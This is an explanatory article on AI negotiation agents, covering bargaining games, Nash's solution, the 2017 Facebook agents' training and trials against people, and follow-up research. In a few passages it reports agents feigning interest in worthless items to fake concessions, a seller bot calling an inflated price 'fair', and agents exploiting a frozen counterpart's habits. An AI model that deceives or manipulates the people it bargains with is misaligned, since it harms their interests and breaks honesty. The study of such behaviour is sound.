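# Negotiation agents that learn: deception, language drift and performance against new counterparts

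## Bargaining games and how they are scored

A negotiation agent is a program that exchanges offers or messages with a counterpart, either a person or another program, to reach a deal that scores well for its own side. Most early agents traded structured offers without language. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained neural networks to bargain by chatting in English. Some of these agents asked for items that were worthless to them and later pretended that giving them up was a concession. When the researchers trained both sides of the conversation at once, the messages moved away from human language.

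Today's agents mostly run on large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a large language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising text. Such a model can bargain without special training, since a researcher can give it the rules and its private goals as text and let it write the messages. To measure how well it bargains, researchers need a game with a score. Most of the work described here uses one of two games.

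### The item-division game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and chat about who will take what. Each player also sees a private list of how many points each book, hat and ball is worth to them, and the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player. A player's score is the total value of the items they get. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10.

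When one player signals that they have a deal, each player separately states the division they think they agreed on. If the two answers conflict, both score zero. Both also score zero if they fail to agree, which Lewis and colleagues allowed players to do after ten turns. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, kept nearly the same rules for language models. Either player can end the chat with a private proposal, the other must respond with their own, and the two proposals must add up exactly to the pool. These rules allow the game to be scored without anyone reading the chat to judge what the players agreed.

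Neither player sees the other's values. Facebook's June 2017 post *Deal or no deal* describes how a player has to infer them from what the other says. For example, someone who asks for the ball presumably values it, although the rules don't require players to ask honestly.

The game mixes competition and cooperation, because the players want the same items but score nothing unless they agree. Liao and colleagues vary this mix by rewarding each player with their own score plus λ times the other's, where λ is between −1 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the original game. At λ = 1 the players share one total and have no reason to compete, and at λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. Unless otherwise stated, "the game" here means the original version.

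### Three books, three hats and a ball

Suppose the pool holds 3 books, 3 hats and 1 ball. Player A values a book at 1, a hat at 2 and the ball at 1. Player B values a book at 2, a hat at 1 and the ball at 1. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player (3 + 6 + 1 for A, 6 + 3 + 1 for B), and there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 ways to divide it.

They might settle on something that looks reasonable: A takes two hats, one book and the ball, and B takes two books and one hat. A scores 6 and B scores 5. But they have wasted something. If A now hands over the book in exchange for B's hat, each gives up an item worth 1 and receives an item worth 2, and the scores rise to 7 and 6. From there no further change helps one player without hurting the other. A deal with that property is Pareto-optimal. Eight of the 32 divisions have it:

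| A takes | A's score | B's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hats, the ball, 2 books | 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 hats, the ball, 1 book | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 hats, the ball | 7 | 6 | 42 |
| 3 hats | 6 | 7 | 42 |
| 2 hats | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 1 hat | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As the first and last rows show, a deal in which one player gives everything away is still Pareto-optimal. The share of Pareto-optimal deals therefore indicates how often the players found the available trades, not who did better. People sometimes miss these trades too. Of the 5,808 human conversations that Lewis and colleagues collected, 80.1% ended in agreement, and 76.9% of the agreed deals were Pareto-optimal. Liao and colleagues put the average score over all Pareto-optimal outcomes of the game at 6.6, which is a useful benchmark for agents' scores.

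Choosing among the eight rows takes a further principle, and the standard one comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational parties should settle where the product of their gains over having no deal is largest. He did not simply postulate the product. He started from conditions that a reasonable settlement ought to meet:

- The parties do not settle on a deal if another one is better for both.
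- If their positions are exactly symmetrical, they gain equally.
- If they would choose a certain deal from a large set, they still choose it when some of the other deals drop out.

He also took the units of each party's satisfaction to be arbitrary, so that doubling all of A's points should change nothing.

The proof starts by rescaling the two parties' points so that the deal with the largest product sits at (1, 1). No available deal can then have scores that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small chance, and otherwise gave (1, 1), would have a product above 1, but 1 is the largest product available. All the deals therefore fit inside a large square that is symmetrical between the parties and has (1, 1) on its edge. If the whole square were available, the first two conditions would require the choice of (1, 1). The third condition then requires the same choice from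 the smaller set of deals that are actually available.

Nash's own illustration was a barter between Bill, who owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. With the values Nash assigned, Bill should give up everything except the box and receive everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60, which is higher than for any other bargain.

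In the books-and-hats example, two rows of the table tie for the largest product, 7 × 6 and 6 × 7. Both give A all the hats and B all the books, so Nash's rule leaves open only who gets the ball. The tie arises because the item-division game does not allow lotteries, which Nash's own setting did. With a lottery, the players could toss a coin for the ball and each get 6.5 points on average, for a product of 42.25, slightly more than 42.

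Using a coin toss is also open to dispute. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Under the usual axioms of rational choice, a coin toss is worth the average of the two outcomes it chooses between, so it cannot be better than both. Yet Nash's rule requires the arbitrator to prefer the toss to either outcome. Peitler prefers to rescale each party's scores so that their best possible outcome counts as 1, then maximise the sum. In the table, both tied rows then score 1.3, so the ball is still unassigned. Peitler accepts this and would leave the choice to a separate tie-breaking rule.

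If A insists on the ball and B gives way, A is a point better off, but if both insist, both may end with zero. The right demand depends on what the other side will do, which is one reason no strategy is best against everyone. Nash also assumed that the parties know each other's preferences and are equally skilled. Because the item-division game violates the first assumption by design, and experiments are usually meant to test the second, his solution is better treated as a benchmark than as a forecast.

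### Bargaining over a price

In the second game, a buyer and a seller haggle over one item by exchanging messages and offers. The buyer has a secret budget and the seller has a secret cost. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The gap between the two prices is the surplus, which a deal divides between buyer and seller. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's bargaining strength by the share of the surplus it captures.

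If a buyer has a budget of $50 and the seller's cost is $30, the surplus is $20. At a price of $35, the buyer gets $15 of it (75%) and the seller gets $5 (25%). When money can change hands, Nash's solution gives both sides the same profit, so the price here would be $40. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) uses this solution as the benchmark for language models that haggle over a kilogram of rice.

Any price between $30 and $50 is Pareto-optimal, since changing it only shifts money from one party to the other. Pareto-optimality is therefore not useful for comparing these prices, though it was useful in the item-division game. However, the price game may have no sensible deal. If the seller's cost is $60, no price suits both parties, and a good agent should walk away.

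Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, put both situations into one formula for the buyer. With budget B, cost C and final price P, a completed deal scores

(B − P) / |B − C|

and no deal scores zero. When the budget exceeds the cost, this is just the buyer's share of the surplus: 1 if the price falls all the way to the seller's cost, 0 if the buyer spends the entire budget. When the cost exceeds the budget, the numerator turns negative. With the $60 cost, a deal at $60 scores (50 − 60)/10 = −1, and Liu and colleagues cut off the score there, so that worse prices also count as −1. Leaving without a deal beats any of them.

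The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a high rate is good when there is a surplus to divide and bad when there is none, because any deal then takes at least one party past its limit. About 35% of the scenarios in their setup have no surplus, so an overall deal rate would count bad deals along with good ones. Other experiments exclude scenarios without a surplus. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes seller costs and buyer values as independent draws between 20 and 100, but it reports only games where the buyer's value is above the seller's cost. Deal rates from the two setups are therefore not directly comparable.

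Even where a deal is always possible, researchers need to consider the deal rate and the share of the surplus together. A buyer who captures an average of 75% of the surplus in completed deals but closes only half the time averages 37.5% overall, less than the 50% from splitting the surplus evenly every time. The same arithmetic applies when agents divide hats and books. An agent that looks very strong on completed deals may look ordinary when researchers count failed negotiations as zeros.

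### How agents learn to play

Imitation learning trains a neural network on recorded negotiations between people until it predicts well what a person would say next at each point in a conversation. The network can then negotiate by generating such lines itself. An agent with only this training is an imitation model, and it has learned what people tend to say, which may not be what earns the most points.

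In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In a bargaining game the reward can be the score of the final deal, so the agent may move towards messages that no person in the recordings would have chosen. The 2017 agents learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

An agent that learns from results needs thousands of negotiations and a counterpart for each one. Self-play provides the counterparts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. The copy can stay frozen or keep learning alongside the agent, and this choice affects whether the messages remain recognisable as English.

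### Why researchers chose negotiation

Negotiation tests language and strategy together. An agent has to work out what it wants the other side to do and then find words that bring it about, and failing at either step lowers its score. Chess tests planning without conversation. The chatbots of 2017 could converse but did little planning, and by Facebook's account they could hold short conversations and handle simple tasks such as booking a restaurant. Bergemann and colleagues argue similarly for testing current language models on price bargaining, where a model must keep to a strict numerical limit over many rounds while the counterpart pushes against it, and still cooperate enough to close a deal.

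The other attraction is that the outcome is a number. Lewis and colleagues cited this advantage early on, and it has become more important because developers now train many language models with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical proof is correct. A program can score a bargaining game from the agreed price and the two reservation prices, so no human judge has to rate the conversation. Offers made in free-flowing chat can be ambiguous, however, because a sentence that mentions $40 could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Liu and colleagues therefore have the agent state each offer in a separate, labelled part of its reply, and Bergemann and colleagues have it submit offers through a command distinct from its messages.

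The score depends only on the deal. One seller in *Used Car Salesbots?* has a reservation price of $1.29 for a bag of rice and offers it at $1.95 as a "fair price". If the buyer agrees, the seller gets the same score as it would have without the misleading description. To measure honesty, the experimenters had to add a separate language model that sees both sides' information and judges what each party said.

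## Learning from human dialogues, then from reward

Lewis, Yarats, Dauphin, Parikh and Batra (2017) first trained their agent to imitate human dialogues so that it would write usable English, then trained it with reinforcement learning to choose words that would raise its score.

### The dialogues

Lewis and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid each worker $0.15 per dialogue, plus a $0.05 bonus for a maximal score. They accepted only workers in the United States with a 95% approval rating and at least 5,000 completed tasks. They collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, where a scenario is one pool of items together with both players' values for them.

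The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, for a total of roughly 290,000 words. The network had to learn English from this text alone, which is very little for the purpose. It helped that the conversations were narrow. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, count 2,719 distinct words in them, against 13,928 in their own, slightly larger collection of dialogues in which people haggle over second-hand goods. Lewis and colleagues also set aside 252 scenarios (526 dialogues) for testing, so that the agent would face combinations of items and values absent from its training.

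Each dialogue supplies two training examples, one from each player's side. For the earlier pool of 3 books, 3 hats and 1 ball, A's example starts with the numbers 3, 1, 3, 2, 1, 1, which stand for three books worth 1 each, three hats worth 2 each and one ball worth 1. The whole conversation follows as a single string of words, with markers to show which turns A wrote and which A read. The example ends with the division, in this case three hats and the ball for A and three books for B. B's example uses B's values and swaps the markers and the order of the two shares. Neither example includes the other player's values, so the network trains only on what a player could see.

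### The imitation model

The network has to predict the final deal as well as each next word. Its main components are gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. In a GRU, learned gates control how much of the old state carries over at each step.

One GRU runs over the six goal numbers, and its final state hᵍ summarises what the player wants. Another runs over the conversation. At each step it combines its previous state, the previous word and the goal summary:

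hₜ = GRU(hₜ₋₁, [E xₜ₋₁, hᵍ])

Here xₜ₋₁ is the previous word, and E is a table with a learned list of numbers for every word in the vocabulary. To predict the next word, the network compares its state with each entry in the same table:

p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g) ∝ exp(Eᵀhₜ)

A closer match makes a word more probable. Supplying the goals g at every step, not just at the start, helps the network learn how people's wording depends on what they value. For example, someone who values the ball highly tends to ask for it.

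The network learns to predict both speakers' words, even though an agent in a live negotiation writes only its own. Predicting both sides lets the network simulate the rest of a conversation, and Lewis and colleagues used this ability for planning.

When the dialogue ends, a classifier predicts who gets what. Two further GRUs read the conversation, one forwards and one backwards, so that the representation of each word reflects what comes before and after it. An attention mechanism then gives each position a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The classifier bases its prediction on the weighted sum of the representations and on the goals. Its prediction can therefore depend mostly on the few words that determine the deal, such as an offer just before "ok".

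The classifier predicts each of the six numbers in the division separately, so its best guesses could give the same ball to both players. To prevent this, the agent goes through every possible division of the pool (32 in the example above) and picks the one with the highest combined probability.

Training adjusts the whole network to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g) − α Σⱼ log p(oⱼ | x₀…x_T, g)

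The first sum covers the words of the dialogue, and the second covers the numbers oⱼ in the final division. Each term is a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. If the network gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at 0.1 it is 2.30, and at 1 it is zero. Lewis and colleagues set α to 0.5, so an error about the division counts half as much as the same error about a word. They left out the second sum for dialogues in which the two people had recorded conflicting deals. The network was tiny by present standards, with a state of 128 numbers while processing the conversation.

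To negotiate, the agent draws a word from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the conversation and repeats this until it produces a marker that ends its turn. It then processes the counterpart's reply one word at a time. The researchers made the agent's output less erratic by sharpening the probabilities before each draw, which amounts to squaring them and rescaling them to sum to 1. If a word has an 80% chance and there is only one alternative, sharpening raises its chance to 94%.

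### Why copying people produces a weak bargainer

The imitation model wrote fluent messages, partly because it repeated what people had written. When it negotiated with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared in the training data. Lewis and colleagues checked the rest by hand and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent English, at least in isolation.

As a negotiator, though, it was too willing to compromise. The loss largely explains this, because it doesn't include the player's score. The network receives the player's values but uses them only to predict what a person with those values would say. Training gives a dialogue in which someone settled for 4 points the same weight as one in which they got 10. In *Deal of No Deal?*, the slides for a talk about the project, Lewis describes the model as knowing nothing about the task. One slide shows it replying "Sounds good to me!"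 to a counterpart who proposes to take everything.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the people in the recordings did not give in so easily, and a perfect copy of them would bargain as well as they did. Another cause is the mix of outcomes in the data. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Be Selfish, But Wisely* that about 80% of the recorded dialogues end in agreement, so the network has few examples of someone refusing a bad offer and sticking to it.

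Another cause, which Lewis and colleagues observe, is that there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so the model often gives an acceptance a higher probability than any particular counter-offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people accept 40% of the time and always begin with "deal". Otherwise they make a counter-offer that begins with one of twelve other words, each 5% likely. A model that copied them exactly would accept 40% of the time. With the sharpening described above, it would accept 84% of the time, because squaring the probabilities shrinks 5% by a much larger factor than 40%. Sharpening therefore makes the messages less erratic but can also make the agent more likely to accept.

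He and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained a similar word-by-word model on their second-hand goods data. In one chat, the model was buying a fitness tracker listed at $60. It offered $52 if the seller would pick the tracker up, an odd condition for a buyer. When the seller insisted on $60 with delivery, the model agreed at once. He and colleagues think such quick deals happen because phrases like "deal" and "I can do that" are common in recorded negotiations.

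### Learning from the score

The reward stage begins with two copies of the imitation model. One stays frozen while the other continues to learn, because the messages drifted away from English when both learned. The copies play the game against each other, and the learner receives its score r. Lewis and colleagues ran 4,086 of these simulated conversations.

The score is a single number at the end of a conversation, and it carries no information about which words earned it. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, deals with this bluntly. If the result was good, it makes every word that the agent chose more likely in the same context, and if the result was bad, it makes all of them less likely. In the 2017 version each word gets the weight

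R(xₜ) = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where T is the length of the dialogue, t is the position of the word, μ is a running average of the scores so far, and γ is a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose the learner scores 8 when its average is 5. A word three steps from the end then gets a weight of 0.95³ × 3 ≈ 2.57.

The update moves the network's parameters in the direction

Σ R(xₜ) ∇ log p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g)

The gradient ∇ log p is the direction of parameter change that most rapidly raises the log-probability of the word xₜ at that point in the conversation. The weight R scales the step, and a negative weight reverses its direction. The sum covers only the learner's own words. The counterpart's words affect the score and form part of the context, but the learner did not choose them, so the update doesn't make them more or less likely.

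No score in this game is below zero, so without subtracting the average, even a poor deal worth 2 points would make the learner's words more likely. If the average is 5, a word three steps from the end gets a weight of −2.57 after that deal and −4.29 after a failed negotiation. The subtraction doesn't change the expected direction of learning, but it can make individual updates much less noisy.

The discount gives later words more influence. A typical human dialogue is about 50 words long, and in the 8-point example, a word 50 steps from the end would get a weight of only 0.95⁵⁰ × 3 ≈ 0.23, less than a tenth of the weight three steps from the end. Learning therefore concentrates on the closing turns, where the agent accepts or holds out. This is debatable for bargaining, because an opening demand can shape everything that follows.

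REINFORCE also can't separate good words from bad ones within a single conversation. If the learner writes a garbled sentence and still gets 8 points, that sentence becomes more likely. Helpful words stand out only over many conversations, because they appear more often in conversations that score well than in ones that score badly. The reward doesn't penalize a garbled sentence that never affects the score.

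The learner also finds out only what works on its frozen counterpart, which is as agreeable as the imitation model. Chawla and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw in the procedure, because a learner with such a partner gains little from concessions and doesn't learn to make them. In an example from their own version of the experiment, the frozen model valued the only hat at 7, each of three balls at 1 and the two books at nothing. The trained agent asked for the hat and all the balls, and the frozen model replied "deal". The agent scored 8 and the frozen model scored 0, the same as it would have got by refusing.

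According to Lewis and colleagues, the imitation stage teaches the agent how language maps to meaning, and the reward stage helps determine which message to send. But both stages adjust the same parameters, so an update meant to make the agent bargain harder can also change its grammar.

### What "end-to-end" means

The title of the 2017 paper calls this end-to-end learning. Learned components turn the words of the chat into the agent's own words and the final deal, without a hand-designed representation of what each message means. The training data consisted only of people's messages and the deals they recorded, and nobody had to label the messages. A few parts are still hand-made, such as the goals, which are supplied as numbers, and the check that rules out impossible divisions.

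Earlier negotiation systems that used language had more steps between reading a sentence and replying to it. Rosenfeld, Zuckerman and colleagues (2014), in *NegoChat*, built an agent that played a job candidate and discussed salary, hours, pension and other terms with a human employer. A classifier first translated the employer's sentence into dialogue acts, drawn from a set of 58 codes that the designers had defined for moves such as offering, accepting or rejecting. A dialogue manager then filled in what the acts left open, such as which salary the employer was accepting. A hand-designed strategy chose a response, and a generator turned it into a sentence by reusing human sentences tagged with the same act.

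This arrangement lets a designer inspect the strategy and change it without touching the language, and NegoChat got better results than the older agent it was built on. But mistakes in the first step affect everything after it. In the trial with people, NegoChat's classifier translated only 54% of their sentences exactly right. The codes can also lose part of the meaning. If an employer accepts a salary only on condition of a ten-hour day, the system records an acceptance of the salary and an offer of ten hours, but not that one depends on the other.

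Konovalov, Artstein and colleagues (2016), in *The Negochat Corpus of Human-agent Negotiation Dialogues*, give an idea of how much work the labels take. They collected 105 negotiations in the same job setting, with 1,484 messages from people, and had two annotators label every message. Collecting the conversations cost slightly under $250, and labelling them cost about $200 more. The labels did not fit 110 of the messages. The scheme also could not express an offer of a company car in return for either longer hours or a smaller pension. People often make offers like that, and a system trained directly on words at least has a chance of learning them.

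Reinforcement learning had already been used for negotiation, but with codes instead of words. Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon (2015), in *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to trade in the board game Settlers of Catan. It chose among 70 trade offers, such as "S4C" for sheep for clay, and three replies (accept, reject or make a counter-offer). The agent won 53% of its games against three rule-based players, while one trained to imitate human trades won 27% against the same players. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues extended the approach to free text. To their knowledge, theirs was the first end-to-end system to use reinforcement learning to get better at achieving a goal in conversations with people.

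The Catan agent had 73 possible moves, whereas an agent that composes messages from a vocabulary of 500 words has about 8 × 10¹⁸ possible seven-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. An agent that started from random words would almost never reach a deal, so it would score zero nearly every time and have almost nothing to learn from. One practical reason to start with imitation is that it narrows the choice to messages that people might send, and reward can then select among them.

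### How later researchers reused the framework

Lewis and colleagues published their code and data, and later researchers have tended to keep most of the framework and replace one part. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) use one component to pick from 50 learned message types and another to put the chosen type into words. The network forms these types by grouping messages according to their effect on the rest of the conversation. Reward adjusts only the component that picks the type.

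He et al. partly returned to hand-made dialogue acts. Simple rules reduce each message to a rough code such as propose(price=50), a trained network chooses the next code, and the system retrieves a human sentence to express it. The network can learn these choices from human dialogues or from reward, and again the reward is not used to train the wording. Chawla et al. kept the original network and most of its settings, but changed the reward to account for the counterpart's points and replaced the agreeable frozen partner with less accommodating ones.

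Large language models can write English before they play any games, so the imitation stage is no longer essential. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use the 2017 scenarios as one of six negotiation tasks and still train against a static counterpart. They train a separate model to predict how well a negotiation will end if the agent sends a particular reply, and reward the agent according to that prediction instead of applying the final score directly to every word. A bad reply can then receive a low reward even if the negotiation went well.

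Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, train language models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on the 2017 game, without training them on the human dialogues. Like the original update, theirs covers only the agent's own words and starts from the score minus an average, but they take the average over repeated attempts at the same scenario. Suppose four attempts at an easy scenario score 8, 8, 10 and 10. Their average is 9, so the words in the 8-point attempts become less likely. Under the 2017 rule with a running average of 5, the words in all four attempts would become more likely, even though two of the attempts scored lower than they could have.

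Wang and colleagues also dropped the frozen counterpart and instead trained both sides at once as separate models, each with its own reward. They did this because they found that an agent trained against a frozen counterpart learns to exploit that counterpart's habits.

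## Planning by simulated conversation, and the trial against people

Reinforcement learning changes the network before any negotiation starts. Lewis and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the network unchanged and adds a search each time the agent has to speak. The agent drafts several messages, simulates how the conversation might end after each one, and sends the draft with the best simulated results. These simulated continuations, called rollouts, can run on the imitation model or on the network that has also learned from reward. Testing each network with and without rollouts gave the researchers four agents to compare.

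### How the agent chooses a message

On each of its turns, the agent takes these steps:

1. It draws 10 candidate messages from the network.
2. It continues the conversation from each candidate to the end five times, drawing both sides' words from the network.
3. For each ending, it asks the classifier for the most probable division of the items. It multiplies its own score under that division by the probability the classifier gives it.
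4. It averages the five results for each candidate and sends the candidate with the highest average.

The value of a candidate message u is therefore

R(u) = (1/5) Σₛ r(oₛ) p(oₛ | xₛ, g)

where xₛ is one of the five simulated conversations, oₛ is the division the classifier reads from it, r(oₛ) is the agent's score for that division, and g is the agent's goals. The probability is in the formula because both sides score zero if they record different divisions. It stands in for the chance that they record the same one.

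Lewis gives an example in the slides for a talk. The counterpart has offered the agent one book and wants the rest. One candidate reply accepts, and the agent gets 2 points in both simulations. Another refuses and demands all three hats. In one simulation the counterpart gives in and the agent gets 9 points, and in the other the counterpart offers two hats and the agent gets 6. The average is 7.5, so the agent refuses. The imitation model on its own would often have accepted.

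The method is only as good as its forecast of the counterpart. Suppose that accepting an offer yields 5 points, and that a counter-offer yields 8 if it succeeds and nothing if the talks fail. If it succeeds in four simulations out of five, its value is 6.4 and the agent sends it. But if real people walk away half the time, the counter-offer is worth only 4, and the agent should have accepted. It needs to succeed at least 62.5% of the time to be worth sending. (These figures assume that the classifier is certain about each division. If the counter-offer is so loosely worded that the classifier gives the division a probability of only 0.7, its value falls to 4.48 and the agent accepts.)

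Five simulations are also too few to give a reliable average. Even if the simulated counterpart walked away half the time, as real people do, the counter-offer would succeed in at least four of the five simulations about 19% of the time. The risk grows with the number of candidates, because the agent picks the highest average and so favours candidates whose simulations went well by chance. If nine of the ten candidates were independent counter-offers of this kind, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them looked better than accepting.

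The network receives the agent's values but none for the simulated counterpart, so it generates the replies that people typically gave at a similar point in a conversation. The simulation also takes the agent's later messages straight from the network, although the agent will actually search again on its next turn. Lewis and colleagues suggest extending the method to a fuller tree search, like those used in Go programs, but warn that a conversation branches into more possible moves than Go does.

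Another weakness is that the ten candidates may all mean the same thing. Yarats and Lewis observe that samples from such a network are often paraphrases of one another, so the choice between them often matters little. Their later agent first picks distinct message types, then writes one candidate for each. Against a version of the agent that did not plan, ordinary rollouts scored 7.81 and rollouts with these more varied candidates scored 8.41.

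### Results against the imitation model

Lewis and colleagues first tested all four agents against the imitation model, on scenarios kept out of training. In each pair of scores below, the agent's own score comes first.

| Agent | Deal rate | Score, all talks | Score, agreed deals | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 87.9% | 5.4 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 6.2 | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 7.1 to 4.2 | 7.9 to 4.7 | 58.6% |
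| Rollouts | 92.9% | 7.3 to 5.1 | 7.9 to 5.5 | 63.7% |
| Both | 94.4% | 8.3 to 4.2 | 8.8 to 4.5 | 74.8% |

Rollouts raised the agent's score about as much as reinforcement learning did, with no further training, and reduced the other side's score less. Two copies of the imitation model scored a combined 10.9 points. With reinforcement learning on one side, the total was 11.3, so most of the agent's gain came from its counterpart's share. With rollouts, the total was 12.4, which means the planning agent also found trades that the imitation model missed.

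The agent with both methods reached more deals than human pairs (94.4% against 80.1%) and scored higher (8.3 against 6.0). Lewis and colleagues make this comparison, but it favours the agent because, although the scenarios were new, the counterpart was the same frozen model the agent had practised against. The agent that used rollouts alone was matched even more closely to its counterpart, because it predicted the counterpart's replies with the same network that produced them.

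### Results against people

The second test used workers on Mechanical Turk. Lewis and colleagues told them they were negotiating with other people, and few appeared to notice that they weren't.

| Agent | Deal rate | Score, all talks | Score, agreed deals | Pareto-optimal deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 76.5% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 69.1% |
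| Rollouts | 72.1% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 78.3% |
| Both | 57.2% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 82.4% |

The agent with both methods averaged 8.0 points in the deals it closed, against 7.1 for its counterparts, but it closed deals in only 57.2% of its negotiations. With failed talks counted as zero, it averaged 4.6, slightly below the plain imitation model's 4.7. Its counterparts averaged 4.2, compared with 5.8 for people facing the imitation model, so its harder bargaining lowered people's scores by an average of 1.6 points without raising its own.

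The high share of Pareto-optimal deals also leaves out talks that ended without a deal. Multiplying it by the deal rate gives the share of all talks that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal, which is 47% for the agent with both methods, 51% for the imitation model, 56% for rollouts alone and 62% for human pairs.

In Facebook's announcement, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the performance of their best agent "matched that of human negotiators". This is true of the people it faced, who scored slightly less than it did. It is not true of people negotiating with each other, who averaged 6.0. (The paper doesn't state whether that 6.0 counts failed talks as zeros. It probably does, because agreed deals would then average about 7.5 points per person, close to what people got in their deals with the agents.)

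### Did reinforcement learning beat imitation?

In the introduction to their paper, Lewis and colleagues state that agents trained with reinforcement learning "outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with humans". The supervised counterparts are the agents that learned only by imitation. There are two natural comparisons, one without rollouts and one with them:

| How failures count | Without rollouts: imitation → reward | With rollouts: imitation → reward |
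|---|---|---|
| Left out | 6.2 → 6.4 | 7.1 → 8.0 |
| As zero | 4.7 → 4.3 | 5.2 → 4.6 |

The claim holds when the average covers only agreed deals, but not when it includes failed negotiations as zeros. The second measure seems the better test, because a failed negotiation scores zero under the rules of the game and in the reward used to train the agents. Averaging only agreed deals also favours stubborn agents almost automatically, because it leaves out the conversations in which stubbornness prevented a deal.

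In the talk, Lewis used a third measure, the agent's score minus its counterpart's over all conversations. The difference was −1.1 for the imitation model, −0.7 for reinforcement learning, −0.2 for rollouts and +0.4 for reinforcement learning and rollouts combined. By this measure, reinforcement learning helps both with and without rollouts. But the players' instructions were to get as many points as they could, and did not mention beating the other player. The measure also treats a failed negotiation as a draw, so an agent that refused every deal would score 0 and rank above three of the four agents.

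The evidence for rollouts is better. The agent that planned with rollouts but had no reward training scored higher than the imitation model, both on agreed deals (7.1 to 6.2) and across all negotiations (5.2 to 4.7). It also had the highest overall average of the four agents.

### Why people walked away

Lewis and colleagues attribute the failures to aggressive bargaining. The agent with both methods averaged 7.2 turns per conversation with people, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model, and tended to rephrase the same demand each turn. People often took nothing rather than yield. The simulated counterpart rarely did this, so neither training nor planning gave the agent much reason to concede.

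In one example of this pattern from Lewis's slides, the agent says it will take the balls and the hat. The person offers other splits, insists on two balls and the book, and asks whether the agent is reading the messages. The agent gives the same sentence four times, and the person ends with "No deal".

He and colleagues saw the same mismatch in their own agents. A model trained on human dialogues often agrees after its partner insists for a few turns, whereas people get annoyed with a partner who never compromises. They set the reward for a failed negotiation at −1 instead of 0, but their agents still learned to refuse to compromise. A penalty for failure has little effect in training if the simulated partner usually gives in before it applies.

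*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021) explains the mechanism more fully. As the learner explores, it makes proposals unlike any in the recorded dialogues. Its frozen partner learned only from those dialogues, so it has no suitable response and fails to punish proposals that a person would reject. The learner ends up repeating the same unfair offer. The agents in this study exchange codes such as "propose" and "insist" instead of sentences, which suggests that the stubbornness does not come from poor English.

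Reinforcement learning and rollouts both relied on an overly agreeable partner. Against people, reinforcement learning alone lowered the deal rate by 9 percentage points and rollouts alone lowered it by 4. Together they lowered it by 19, more than the sum of the separate drops. Against the imitation model, each method raised the rate.

Agents that used rollouts would also open a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. In the recorded dialogues, messages that begin this way usually come at the end, and the other side rarely argues further. Lewis and colleagues think that the simulations therefore predicted acceptance. When Yarats and Lewis later looked for this behaviour in their own agents, they found it only in those that used rollouts.

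If training against an agreeable partner causes the walk-aways, training against a tougher one should reduce them. Chawla and colleagues tested this by training one agent against the usual frozen imitation model and another against an agent that had already learned to bargain hard. Both learners received only their own score as reward. People walked away from 19.8% of conversations with the first and 9.7% with the second. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't show how an agent would do with other kinds of partner.

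Two features of the 2017 trial make it harder to predict how often people would walk away in other settings. The participants thought they were refusing a stubborn person and might have treated a stubborn program differently. They may also have had little to lose by refusing. During the earlier data collection, workers received a flat fee and a bonus only for a maximal score, so refusing a poor split cost them no money. Lewis and colleagues do not report whether the trial paid participants the same way.

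### How firm the numbers are

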